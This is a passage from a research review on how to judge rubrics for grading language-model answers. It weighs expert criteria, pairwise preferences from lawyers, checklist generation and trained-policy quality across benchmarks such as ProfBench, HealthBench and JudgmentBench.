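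Expert rubrics avoid unexplained labels because the experts write down what they want. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of human criteria that a generated rubric recovers, and this measure doesn't depend on which response won a comparison. But experts' criteria have faults too. Tkachenko and colleagues left out the chemistry section of ProfBench because some of its criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. They also found that the expert-written answers in HealthBench don't score highly on HealthBench's own rubrics. The answers may be at fault, or the physicians' criteria may miss some of what makes an answer good.

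A model usually has to apply the expert rubric, which adds more error. On ProfBench, the kappa between GPT-5 mini's verdicts and the experts' was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. Length could also raise the correlation between two rubrics if longer answers pass more criteria on both. Ranking the same eight answers by length alone would be a useful baseline.

There is some evidence that experts judge answers better by comparing them than by scoring them with a rubric. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences from practising lawyers on 30 legal tasks. They had a model write answers at three intended levels of quality and checked how well each kind of judgement recovered that order. The pairwise preferences did substantially better, with an average rank correlation of 0.908. This supports using preference labels as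 a benchmark, at least when specialists provide them in their own field. The support is weaker for labels from people who can't check the facts. A model told to write a worse answer may also produce faults that are unusually easy to spot in a comparison.

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, found a conflict between human ratings and the criteria people write. They had GPT-4o write checklists in six different ways and tried them with eight judges, and no method was consistently best. They then looked for individual criteria that made a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, agree less with human ratings. They read about a hundred of these and considered over 85% usable, and 77% of the usable ones matched criteria that people had written. Removing a single criterion usually changed the scores very little, so some criteria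 may have looked harmful by chance. The ratings are also unreliable, so a criterion that lowers agreement with them isn't necessarily bad. In one of the two datasets, the expert raters' scores correlated at only 0.35 on easy prompts and 0.52 on hard ones.

For developers who want a training signal, the most relevant measure is the quality of the trained policy. The editing experiments by Skalnes and colleagues suggest that agreement on a fixed set of answers can be misleading for this purpose. But the policy also has to be graded. In Rubricon's training experiment, a model graded it using physicians' criteria, so the result again depends on an expert rubric.

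The result also depends on how the policy was trained. In Fan and Yoon's HealthBench tests, Qwen3-4B trained with a different algorithm, Dr. GRPO, scored 13.28 without rubric revisions, slightly higher than with their full method. Comparing rubrics therefore requires keeping the algorithm fixed and repeating the training several times.

Testing several rubric-writing methods on the same prompts with all three measures would show how often the rankings conflict. *JudgmentBench* already has rubric scores and preferences from lawyers for the same tasks, so researchers could start with those two measures and train policies on similar legal questions for the third.
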